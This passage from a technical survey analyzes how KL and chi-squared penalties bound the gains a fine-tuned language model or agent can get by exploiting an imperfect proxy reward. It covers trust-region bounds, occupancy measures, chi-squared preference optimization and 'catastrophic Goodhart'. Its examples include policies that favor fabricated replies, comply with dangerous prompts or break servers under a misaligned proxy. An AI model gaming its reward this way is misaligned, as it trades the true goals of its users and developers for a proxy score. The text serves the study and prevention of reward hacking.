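The bounds above treat a complete reply as a single sample. But language models write replies one token at a time, and an agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone learns whether it succeeded. Developers mostly log divergence per token or per step, and a value that looks negligible at that scale can leave no guarantee for the whole output.

### The chain rule for KL divergence

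Let c_t be the context at token t, meaning the prompt plus all the tokens before t. A policy's probability for a complete reply is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the likelihood ratio is a product too:

w(y) = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T, where w_t = π(y_t | c_t) / π₀(y_t | c_t)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging over the trained policy's replies then gives the chain rule:

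KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_t E_π[KL_t(c_t)]

where KL_t(c_t) is the divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions in context c_t.

At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token reply has a divergence of 10 nats. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound after 200 tokens. By 1,000 tokens, a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 replies from the reference could be certain under the new policy.

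A shift of 0.01 nats is hard to notice at any one token. It is about the divergence that results from changing a fifty-fifty choice between two words to 57–43. Over 1,000 such choices, the first word appears about 500 times under the reference and 570 times under the trained policy, with a standard deviation of about 16 in each case. Someone who counted the words could tell which policy wrote the text almost 99% of the time. Even so, if the words are synonyms, true reward may not have changed.

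Rényi divergences of order above 1 do not add up exactly across steps, but the total over T steps is at most T times the largest divergence in any single context. Caps on the probability ratio therefore multiply, so a cap of 1.01 on every token allows a ratio of up to about 21,000 for a 1,000-token reply.

### The performance difference identity

Reinforcement learning has a second way to add up small changes, which tracks reward instead of probability. At each step the policy sees a state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Let V₀(s) be the total discounted reward that the reference expects from state s onwards. The advantage A₀(s, a) is how much that expectation rises if the policy takes action a now and follows the reference afterwards. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement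 Learning*, used advantages to work out when a changed policy is certain to be better. The underlying identity is

J − J₀ = E_π[Σ_t γ^t A₀(s_t, a_t)]

The proof starts from the advantage, which is the average of r_t + γV₀(s_{t+1}) − V₀(s_t). Multiplying these terms by γ^t and summing them cancels every intermediate value and leaves the trained policy's total discounted reward minus V₀(s₀). The average of this difference is J − J₀.

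The identity is exact at any divergence, but it averages over the states the trained policy visits, and records exist only for the reference policy.

### What trust-region bounds limit

The usual workaround is a surrogate, L, which uses states from the reference policy and actions from the trained policy. A developer can estimate L from records of the reference policy by reweighting single actions, because their likelihood ratios are far less extreme than those of whole sequences. For small changes in the policy, L matches the performance difference J − J₀ to first order. For larger changes, trust-region bounds give an upper limit on the error.

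Kakade and Langford proved such a bound for mixtures that follow a new policy with probability α at each step and the old one otherwise. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended it to any pair of policies:

J − J₀ ≥ L − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage and α is the largest total variation between the two policies' action distributions in any state. The trained policy's expected advantage in a state and the change in which states it visits are each at most proportional to α, and multiplying them gives the α² in the penalty. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, the penalty grows with the square of the task's length.

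*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) replaced the largest total variation with its average over the states the reference visits. The penalty becomes 2γε′/(1 − γ)² times that average. The factor ε′ is still a worst-case quantity, the largest absolute value of the trained policy's expected advantage in any state. The paper describes the result as a bound on the surrogate's worst-case approximation error.

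Reward can fall sharply even when the error is small, because L can be strongly negative. A tight bound then confirms the fall. The guarantee applies to whichever reward the advantages measure, so if training uses a proxy, a positive value for L minus the penalty certifies an improvement only in the proxy.

Achiam and colleagues derive a limit on how far reward can fall under one kind of update. If training maximizes L while keeping the average KL below δ, the new policy must have L ≥ 0, because leaving the policy unchanged gives L = 0. Reward can then fall by at most √(2δ)·γε′/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,400ε′. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, total reward cannot exceed 100, so the limit is vacuous unless ε′ is below about 0.07. Training on a proxy doesn't guarantee L ≥ 0 for true reward, so the limit may not apply to true reward.

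Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty from their 2015 theorem would make training steps very small, and that limiting KL in every state was impractical. They limited the average KL across states instead, which worked about as well in their experiments as limiting the maximum. Language-model training still uses this substitution. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the 2015 bound but replaces the maximum over prompts with a batch average "for tractability". *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) also build on the 2015 bound. These methods can train well, but limiting the average does not meet the theorem's condition.

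### Trust Region Masking at 4,096 tokens

Language-model training usually has no discount (γ = 1), which makes the classical penalty infinite. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the bound for replies of at most T tokens, with a penalty that grows as T(T − 1). In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate how large this penalty gets and look for tighter bounds.

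In their setting, the reference is the policy that generated the training samples. It differs from the policy in training even when they have the same weights, because the generation and training software round numbers differently. Reward lies between 0 and 1. The symbol ε now denotes the largest total variation at any token, and δ the largest KL at any token. Li and colleagues average this KL over the reference's outputs, the reverse of the direction used above, but Pinsker's inequality and the chain rule hold in both directions.

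The performance difference identity gives the surrogate's error as a sum over token positions. Each term is at most 2 × (largest expected advantage) × (total variation between the two policies' context distributions at that position). The classical argument bounds the advantage by 2ε and the total variation by (t − 1)ε. The sum is then at most 2T(T − 1)ε², which is at most T(T − 1)δ by Pinsker's inequality. With T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, this bound on the error is about 1,677, even though the reward is at most 1.

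The chain rule gives a tighter bound on the second factor. After t − 1 tokens, the KL between the context distributions is at most (t − 1)δ, so their total variation is at most √((t − 1)δ/2), which grows only with the square root of length. The sum is at most (4/3)T^(3/2)δ, or 35.0. If the KL for the whole reply is known to be at most D, the sum is also at most 2T√(δD), which is 8.2 for D = 0.01. Using total variation directly gives a bound of 4TεV, where V is the total variation for the whole reply. With ε = 0.005 and V = 0.05, this is 4.1.

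The same information also limits the change in true reward directly, through the single-draw bounds of the previous section:

| Known limits, for 4,096 tokens | Surrogate error at most | Change in true reward at most |
|---|---|---|
| Token KL 0.0001 | 35.0 (classical: 1,677) | 0.45 |
| Also, whole-reply KL 0.01 | 8.2 | 0.07 |
| Also, token TV 0.005 and whole-reply TV 0.05 | 4.1 | 0.05 |

Even 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible reward, although Li and colleagues call their guarantee non-vacuous. The values in the last column are much smaller because true reward cannot leave its range, while the surrogate adds up 4,096 separate effects and can exceed that range. The direct limit is better for someone who only wants to know how far a trained policy's performance can have fallen. But it cannot certify an improvement, so a training algorithm needs the surrogate for that.

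Getting the surrogate bound below 1 at this length requires a much smaller divergence per token. The classical bound requires a maximum KL of 0.00000006 nats. The chain-rule bound requires 0.0000029 nats, which is 35 times smaller than the value in the example. If the whole-reply KL shrinks in proportion to the token maximum, a token maximum of 0.000012 nats is enough, but the whole reply must then stay within 0.0012 nats. The bounds can be tightened for a reward between 0 and 1, because the expected advantage is then at most ε rather than 2ε. This halves every surrogate figure in the table, but the smallest is still 2.

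Another bound from the same paper replaces one of the two worst-case factors with the average total variation at each position. This bound can fall below 1 with the maximum KL still at 0.0001 if the average total variation is below about 0.0002 per token.

The training method computes the KL at every token of a sampled reply and discards the whole reply if any value exceeds δ. The error bound requires the KL to stay within δ in every context the policy could reach, including ones that no sample contains. If this assumption held, the method would discard nothing, so Li and colleagues treat the share of accepted replies as a test of it and recommend keeping that share above 70%. They also prove a guarantee that does not need the assumption, but it subtracts the share of rejected replies and the whole-reply total variation from the certified gain.

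In experiments on mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, masking kept training stable with δ at 0.05. That is about 17,000 times the value the chain-rule bound would require at 4,096 tokens, so the bound can't explain that stability.

### Why a small average does not control the worst token

Li and colleagues prove that no function of the whole-reply KL can bound the largest per-token KL. In their example, the two policies agree in every context except one, which occurs with probability p and where their KL is 1 nat. The whole-reply KL is then p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the largest per-token KL stays at 1 nat.

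They also describe how mixture-of-experts models can produce such a token. These models send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones. A token might then have probability 0.9 in the generating software and 0.001 in the training software. That is a KL of at least 5.9 nats at one position, but only 0.0014 nats per token when averaged over 4,096 positions, so the reply would pass an average limit of 0.002. In the experiments, neither an average limit of 0.002 nor a maximum of 0.1 stabilized training alone, but using both did.

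PPO, the most common algorithm for this kind of training, does not solve the problem. It stops rewarding a change once the likelihood ratio of the sampled token leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues point out that a token's probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.80 within that range, which moves 0.19 of the probability mass. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves less than 0.01 of the mass, but its ratio of 100 is far outside the range.

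The worst context matters more when a user can choose it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for something dangerous. The reference policy complies with it one time in 1,000, and the trained policy always complies. The KL on that prompt is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.0007 to the average over all prompts. This rightly counts as a small change when bounding average reward, but such a bound does not protect against a user who sends that prompt every time.

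### Occupancy measures

When actions change the world, the policy's later states depend on its earlier choices. An occupancy measure records both. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a)]

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the share of discounted time the policy spends taking action a in state s. Average reward per step is just the expected reward under μ_π, so all the single-draw bounds apply to a long task once occupancy measures replace the output distributions. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, its average can fall by no more than the total variation between the two occupancy measures.

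Similar action distributions alone do not guarantee similar true performance. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the proxy reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. The trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference, so their action distributions look alike. But its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range, because each small reduction affects the state from which the next decision starts.

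### An environment that defeats any per-step penalty

Their Theorem A.5 generalizes the point to penalties based on any f-divergence, a class that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation. The penalty is any fixed increasing function of the divergence averaged over the steps of a task, and it is subtracted from the proxy reward. For any such penalty and any correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment whose proxy has that correlation with true reward under the reference, and in which some policy improves the penalized objective but has lower true reward than the reference.

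The proof uses four states. Two of them never change, and the proxy agrees with true reward there, which makes the proxy and true reward correlated. The other two can represent a working server and a permanently broken one. True reward is 1 per step while the server works and −1 once it is broken, and the proxy swaps these values. At each step, the reference policy breaks a working server with probability 1 − γ, and the trained policy does so with probability 2(1 − γ).

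With γ = 0.999 and a correlation of 0.5, those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.002, and the KL between the two action distributions is 0.0004 nats. In tasks that involve the server, the share of discounted time the server is broken for rises from a half to two thirds. Average true reward falls by 0.083 and the proxy rises by the same amount. The average KL per step over all tasks is only 0.00003 nats, so the penalty coefficient β would have to exceed 2,600 to cancel the proxy's gain. With γ = 0.9999 it would have to exceed about 26,000, and the required β keeps growing with task length, so no value fixed in advance is large enough for every task.

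The theorem concerns a penalty averaged over steps, so it is consistent with the chain rule. In the server example, the discounted KL summed over the steps is 0.032 nats, and this total barely changes as the task gets longer. A coefficient of 2.6 on the total cancels the proxy's gain at either value of γ. More generally, the data-processing inequality implies that the KL between occupancy measures is at most the discounted sum of the per-step KLs. A small total therefore limits how far outcomes can shift, even though a small average over a long task may not.

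### Single replies and agents

For ordinary fine-tuning on single replies, measuring divergence over actions is equivalent to measuring it over occupancy. If the whole reply counts as one action, the prompt is the only state, and training doesn't change which prompts arrive. The prompt's probability cancels from the likelihood ratio, so every f-divergence between occupancy measures equals the same divergence between reply distributions, averaged over prompts. If each token counts as an action, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the per-token KLs. Their proof requires deterministic transitions and exactly one sequence of actions leading to each state. Text generation satisfies both conditions, since a prefix can arise only from its own tokens.

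Agents generally satisfy neither condition, because a web page or a user can respond unpredictably and many sequences of commands can leave a computer in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction between divergence in actions and divergence in states to return once developers trained language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools. For such systems, divergence in actions can overstate or understate how much the results change. A coding agent that switches to an equivalent command at every step accumulates a large KL divergence while producing the same files. An agent that becomes slightly more likely to delete something irreplaceable has almost the same per-step KL as before, but it may do far more damage over a long deployment.

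Occupancy measures capture the difference, and Laidlaw and colleagues use them to prove their guarantee for optimizing a proxy, but they are harder to estimate. Developers can calculate the divergence in actions directly from token log-probabilities, but the probability of reaching a state also depends on the environment, which they usually cannot write down. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second network to distinguish the states and actions of the two policies, and use its output to estimate the likelihood ratio. This estimate is likely to be least reliable for states that the reference almost never visited, because the network has few reference examples of them.

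## Proofs about optimizing an imperfect reward under a KL or chi-squared penalty

The bounds so far don't depend on the proxy reward, so they give the same guarantee whether the policy was trained on a good proxy or a bad one. But developers measure the proxy throughout training, and they can compare it with true reward on the reference policy's outputs. Together, these measurements sometimes let them prove that true reward has risen.

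### Bounding the proxy's error

Write the proxy reward as r̂ = r + e, where e is its error, and let Ĵ and Ĵ₀ be the expected proxy rewards of the trained and reference policies. Then

J − J₀ = (Ĵ − Ĵ₀) − (E_π[e] − E_π₀[e])

Developers can measure the first bracket. The second is the rise in the average error, and every earlier bound on a rise in loss applies to it. The finite-variance bound gives

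J − J₀ ≥ (Ĵ − Ĵ₀) − SD₀(e) · √χ²

In the toy case, the proxy overrates the fabricated reply by 2 and scores the others correctly, so the error's standard deviation under the reference is 0.199. At a χ² divergence of 4.28, the average error can rise by at most 0.41. The proxy rose by 0.59, so true reward must have risen by at least 0.18, and it actually rose by 0.21.

The KL bounds are weaker than the chi-squared bound here because the error is large but rare, which makes its standard deviation a tenth of its range. Pinsker's inequality uses only the range, which is 2, and allows the average error to rise by 1.15, so it guarantees no gain. The two-outcome bound also uses the error's average under the reference and guarantees a gain of 0.07.

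### Theorem 5.1 and the penalty it recommends

Subtracting true reward from the proxy only makes sense if both are in the same units. A proxy such as average traffic speed has different units from commute time, so Laidlaw and colleagues use correlation instead. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference's outputs, and let g be the proxy's gain in standard deviations, (Ĵ − Ĵ₀)/SD₀(r̂). Their Theorem 5.1 states that, for positive ρ,

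(J − J₀)/SD₀(r) ≥ (1/ρ) · [g − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

For tasks with many steps, the expectations and χ² refer to occupancy measures.

The proof applies the finite-variance bound to a different error. It rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, giving z (true) and ẑ (proxy), and takes ẑ − ρz as the error. This error has variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ² under the reference, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average under the trained policy is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). This average equals g minus ρ times the standardized gain in true reward, and rearranging gives the theorem.

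Multiplying the right-hand side by constants turns it into a training objective: maximize Ĵ − λ√χ², with

λ = SD₀(r̂) · √(1 − ρ²)

The coefficient λ is the standard deviation of the residuals from a linear regression of the proxy on true reward. It is zero when the proxy and true reward are perfectly correlated, and 0.6 times the proxy's standard deviation when their correlation is 0.8.

The toy correlation is 0.815, and the standard deviations of the proxy and true reward are 0.343 and 0.286. The proxy's gain of 0.59 is 1.72 standard deviations, from which the theorem subtracts √(0.336 × 4.28) = 1.20. Dividing the remaining 0.52 by 0.815 and converting back to reward gives a certified gain of 0.18. The same calculation for the two weaker KL penalties of the first section gives:

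| β | Gain in proxy | χ² | Change in true reward is at least | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.59 | 4.28 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| 0.28 | 1.60 | 56.8 | +0.098 | +0.099 |
| 0.14 | 1.88 | 97.6 | −0.084 | −0.083 |

To apply the theorem, developers need ρ and SD₀(r), which they can estimate by measuring true reward on the reference's outputs. Rare errors make this estimate unreliable. If a sample of toy replies happens to contain no fabrication, the proxy and true reward agree on every reply, so the measured correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

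### When the bound certifies an improvement

A negative right-hand side, as in the last row, is compatible with a fall in true reward and also with a rise. The theorem certifies an improvement only when the right-hand side is positive, and there is a simple way to tell when that happens. Because the likelihood ratio w averages to 1 under the reference, the change in any expected reward is its covariance with w. So g/√χ² is the correlation between w and the proxy. Call it κ. The right-hand side is positive exactly when

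κ² + ρ² > 1

The likelihood ratio must correlate with the proxy, and the proxy with true reward, strongly enough to guarantee that the ratio also correlates with true reward. The sum is 1.35, 1.04 and 0.97 for the three rows of the table. With a proxy correlation of 0.5, κ must exceed 0.87.

The reference policy scores zero on the right-hand side, so an exact maximizer scores at least zero, which means its true reward is no lower than the reference's. In this sense, the objective provably avoids reward hacking. It doesn't guarantee improvement, however. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive.

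In their example for correlations up to ½, at least half of the proxy's variance comes from a situation in which the policy's action affects neither reward. The policy can't change how often that situation arises, so its likelihood ratio can't vary with that part of the proxy, and κ stays low. Something similar could happen with a language model if the proxy and true reward were correlated mainly because both are higher on easy prompts. For single replies, subtracting each prompt's average reward under the reference before computing the correlation fixes this. The proof still works because training does not change the prompts. In the example, the correlation then becomes exactly 1.

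Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all reward functions with a given mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy:

(J − J₀)/SD₀(r) ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

This comes from splitting w − 1 into a part proportional to the proxy, of size g, and a remainder of size √(χ² − g²). True reward has a component ρ along the proxy, and the rest of it, of size √(1 − ρ²), may point directly opposite the remainder of w − 1.

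The improvement over Theorem 5.1 is greatest for weak proxies. With a correlation of 0.1, no gain in the proxy and a χ² of 1, the bound in Theorem 5.1 is a fall in true reward of 9.95 standard deviations, while the exact limit is 0.995. In the first row of the table, the exact bound equals the actual gain of 0.21 because the toy example has only three replies. Only two reward functions then have the right mean, standard deviation and correlation, and the toy true reward is the worse one. The other gives the fabrication a reward of 2.75. A real model has far more possible replies, so the worst case can be much further from the truth.

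### What each penalty does to the optimal policy

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and divides by the normalizing constant Z. If the proxy reward r̂ lies between 0 and B, then Z is at least 1, so no probability grows by more than a factor of exp(B/β). With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000.

Only very rare outputs get close to the limit. Suppose a single output scores 1 and all others score 0. If the reference produces it once in a million replies, the optimal policy produces it 2.2% of the time, about 21,600 times as often. If the reference produces it once in 10,000 replies, the optimal policy produces it 69% of the time, about 6,900 times as often.

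For the chi-squared penalty, the objective is

maximize E_π[r̂] − (β/2) χ²(π‖π₀)

The factor ½ makes the two penalties nearly equal for small changes. Adding a little probability to output y increases the expected proxy at a rate r̂(y) and the penalty at a rate βw(y). At the optimum, no transfer of probability can help, so r̂(y) − βw(y) must have the same value ν for every output the policy uses. Outputs that score below ν get probability zero. Hence

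w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − ν)/β)

where ν makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio now grows linearly with the proxy, while under KL it grew exponentially. If the proxy has range B, no ratio can exceed the smallest one by more than B/β. The smallest is at most 1, since the ratios average to 1, so the largest is at most 1 + B/β. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this is 11. The output that appeared once in 10,000 replies now appears in 0.11% of them.

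If β is large enough that no ratio reaches zero, the formula simplifies to w = 1 + (r̂ − Ĵ₀)/β. The gain in true reward is its covariance with w, so

J − J₀ = Cov₀(r̂, r)/β

For a single prompt, then, any proxy with a positive correlation produces an improvement, even if it badly misjudges particular outputs. This requires β to be at least the proxy's average minus its minimum, which is 0.11 in the toy case. At that value, the chi-squared optimum gives the correct reply 82% of the time and the fabricated one 18%. Under KL, the optimum never gives the correct reply more than 32% of the time, whatever the value of β.

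The toy case favors the chi-squared penalty because the correct reply is nine times as common under the reference as the fabricated one. If the rare reply were the valuable one, the same chi-squared policy would score 0.18, while the policy optimized under a KL penalty with β = 0.14 would score 0.99. The chi-squared penalty also fails when β is 0.01 or below, because the optimal policy then always gives the fabricated reply.

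### Chi-squared preference optimization

In practice, developers estimate the proxy from limited data. The estimate is least accurate for outputs that the reference rarely produces, and these are also the outputs whose probability can increase by the largest factor under a KL penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this problem for a fixed dataset in which the reference generates two replies to each prompt and a person picks the better one. The paper assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person picks reply a over reply b with probability S(r(a) − r(b)), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

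A widely used method for such data, direct preference optimization (DPO), never fits a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's log ratio reveals the reward up to a constant, since r̂ = β ln w + β ln Z. DPO substitutes β ln w for the reward and trains the policy to predict the recorded choices:

maximize Σ ln S(β ln w(y₊) − β ln w(y₋))

where y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one. Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, replaces ln w with w + ln w:

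maximize Σ ln S(β[w(y₊) + ln w(y₊)] − β[w(y₋) + ln w(y₋)])

It also clips the difference inside S to a fixed range. The new function corresponds to a penalty of β(χ²/2 + KL). The penalty includes KL because a pure chi-squared optimum can give some replies probability zero, so their reward can't be recovered from the ratio. Any positive weight on the KL part is enough for the guarantee. The ratio cap is still roughly linear in B/β, and is about 8.8 for B = 1 and β = 0.1.

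The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. Let C be 1 + χ²(π*‖π₀), the measure of coverage from the first section. With a suitable β, n comparisons and N candidate policies, Huang and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ constant × √(C · ln(N/δ)/n)

A policy with C = 10 requires ten times as many comparisons as one with C = 1 for the same guarantee. The reference has C = 1, so with enough data the trained policy cannot be much worse than the reference. Theorists call this a guarantee under single-policy coverage because it doesn't depend on the coverage of other candidate policies.

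The constant grows exponentially with the range of true reward, because when the gap between two replies is large, people choose the better one almost every time, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. The guarantee also requires that the candidates include the exact penalized optimum. The best β depends on C. A developer who doesn't know C can set β proportional to 1/√n, but the error then grows with C instead of √C.

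The proof shows what the chi-squared penalty contributes. Let ε be the typical error of the estimated reward on the reference's outputs. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error on the trained policy's outputs is at most about ε√(1 + χ²), and

ε√(1 + χ²) ≤ (β/2)(1 + χ²) + ε²/(2β)

The first term on the right is the penalty plus a constant. A policy can exploit errors in the estimated reward only by moving away from the reference, and what it gains from those errors is at most the penalty plus β/2 + ε²/(2β). A KL penalty doesn't cancel the error in this way because χ² can be enormous even when KL is small.

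### An example where DPO fails

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four replies. A safe reply, worth 0.5, makes up half of the reference policy's output, and a useless reply, worth 0, makes up nearly all of the rest. Two rare replies each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which.

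With n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare reply appears in the data. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the method may choose the wrong one. If it does, β = 0.05 gives these policies:

| | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reply | 50% | 4.3% | 99.5% |
| Rare reply with an overestimated reward | 0.05% | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Other two replies | 49.95% | about 0% | about 0% |
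| Expected true reward | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Huang and colleagues give an example in which DPO lowers the probability of every reply in the data, including the safe one that people preferred, and moves that probability to a reply nobody evaluated. They offer it as one explanation for why researchers have seen preferred replies become less likely during real DPO training.

A larger β helps DPO. At a β of about 0.145, the policy earns 0.47, which is 0.03 less than the safe reply, while χPO with its best β earns 0.003 less. So this example alone doesn't show that a well-tuned KL penalty fails. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every β.

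### Later results on KL penalties

The failure comes from combining a KL penalty with an uncorrected reward estimate. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the KL penalty but subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. With this pessimistic estimate, a KL penalty also needs only single-policy coverage. In the four-reply example, both rare replies would get low scores because the data include neither, and the exponential reweighting would then suppress them.

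Their guarantee concerns a different quantity, however. Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward, whereas Zhao and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward minus the KL penalty. The second kind of guarantee implies the first at a cost. If a policy is within ε of the best penalized value, then for any comparison policy π*,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε + β KL(π*‖π₀)

The number of samples required for the penalized objective grows as 1/(βε), which is slower than the usual 1/ε² when β is fixed. But making the extra term as small as ε requires shrinking β in proportion to ε, which brings the growth back to 1/ε². The number of samples also depends on coverage of the penalized optimum, which can get worse as β shrinks.

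For a chi-squared penalty, Zhao and colleagues need neither a pessimistic estimate nor any coverage condition. They attribute this to the penalty's strength, which keeps both the optimal and the learned policy close to the reference. Learning is easier partly because the optimal policy it aims for departs less from the reference.

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that KL-penalized learning can work without a pessimistic estimate too. Their proof relies on every candidate optimum having likelihood ratios between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the required number of comparisons includes the factor (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1, the value used in their simulations. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 80 billion, too large for the guarantee to be useful.

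The most complete answer so far covers problems with S possible prompts and A possible replies, where the learner observes rewards directly. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, prove that a pessimistic estimate with a KL penalty has an error of at most about

the smaller of SAC/(βn) and √(SAC/n)

up to logarithmic factors, where C is now the largest likelihood ratio of the penalized optimum. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, so the dependence on coverage is unavoidable under this objective. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains similar fast rates under single-policy coverage for the KL divergence with its arguments swapped.

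These results narrow the gap between the two penalties in theory, but they are difficult to implement. Ji and colleagues calculate the uncertainty allowance from how often each reply appears in the data. A language model rarely writes the same long reply twice, so a developer would need some other measure of uncertainty. χPO avoids this problem because its penalty depends only on likelihood ratios.

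### Catastrophic Goodhart

All of these guarantees assume that rewards are bounded. Otherwise, a KL penalty may not limit the proxy reward at all. When errors are heavy-tailed, the earlier construction by Kwa and colleagues produces an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. They call the resulting failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

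Suppose the proxy's error is heavy-tailed but true reward is not. The construction raises the probability of a proxy score above t from q(t) to c/t, which adds at least about c to the expected proxy. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/q(t))

If q(t) = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the divergence stays near c. The divergence goes to zero if q(t) = t^(−3), because the logarithm then grows far more slowly than t. Kwa and colleagues define a tail as heavy when it eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every a > 0, which is the property that makes the divergence go to zero for any fixed c.

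True reward has thin tails, so it can change by at most σ√(2KL) and returns to the reference's level as the divergence shrinks. The policy earns an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the reference, and not much worse. "Catastrophic" therefore means that all the benefit of training is lost.

The construction also works for language models, because the reward depends only on the finished text and a policy can produce any distribution over finished texts, including the one used in the construction. Increasing β doesn't help, because the proxy can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks toward zero. The usual formula for the optimum also doesn't apply, since its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

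The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty would more likely lead to both a large proxy reward and a large KL, with an uncertain effect on true reward. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL. In their informal argument, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits the proxy and how severely it does so. More severe exploits need not increase the KL. Once each exploit earns a huge score, a policy that must stay within the limit loses less proxy reward by giving up quality than by exploiting less often.

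### Bounded rewards and independent errors

A bounded proxy rules out the construction, because t can't exceed the bound. A developer can bound any proxy by clipping it to a fixed range, but this is a problem when extreme values matter. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. The clipping should also apply to each output's score, not to the average. If the objective flattens out only as the average proxy becomes large, a policy can still reach that region through a few extreme scores and then reduce its KL almost to zero.

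Thin-tailed errors are also harmless if they are independent of true reward. Suppose that, under the reference, true reward is normal with variance 1 and the error is normal with variance 4. The KL-penalized optimum raises average true reward by 1/β and average error by 4/β. Only a fifth of the proxy's gain is true reward, but true reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for such errors in general, expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if true reward has no upper bound under the reference.

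Independence between the error and true reward is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the error has variance 4 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is still right on average at every level of true reward. But its highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores stops improving true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and true reward explains why true reward declined in earlier training experiments, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined appear to have thin tails.

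### Measurements of reward-model tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia scores for random text and the Starling scores for Llama's text looked roughly normal. The Starling scores for random text were ambiguous, but Llama's text is the more relevant test because it comes from a plausible reference policy.

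They also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs. The best one scored only 2.24, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The construction requires a large increase in reward for a small divergence.

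This evidence is reassuring about those two models but covers little of the tail. A sample of 16,000 gives almost no information about outputs with a probability of one in a million, which a KL penalty with β = 0.1 can make common. The search reached further into the tail but covered a tiny share of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The measurements are also of the whole proxy rather than its error alone. A thin-tailed proxy suggests a thin-tailed error but doesn't guarantee one, because heavy tails in the error and in the true reward could cancel.

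### When chi-squared also fails

Chi-squared reacts much more strongly to the same construction. Raising an event's probability from q to c/t produces a chi-squared divergence of about c²/(t²q). If q = t^(−k), this is c²t^(k−2), which grows with t when k is above 2 and shrinks when k is below 2. With c = 10, every policy in this table raises the average error by at least about 10:

| Tail of the error | Threshold t | KL | Chi-squared |
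|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−3), finite variance | 10⁴ | 0.020 | 1,000,000 |
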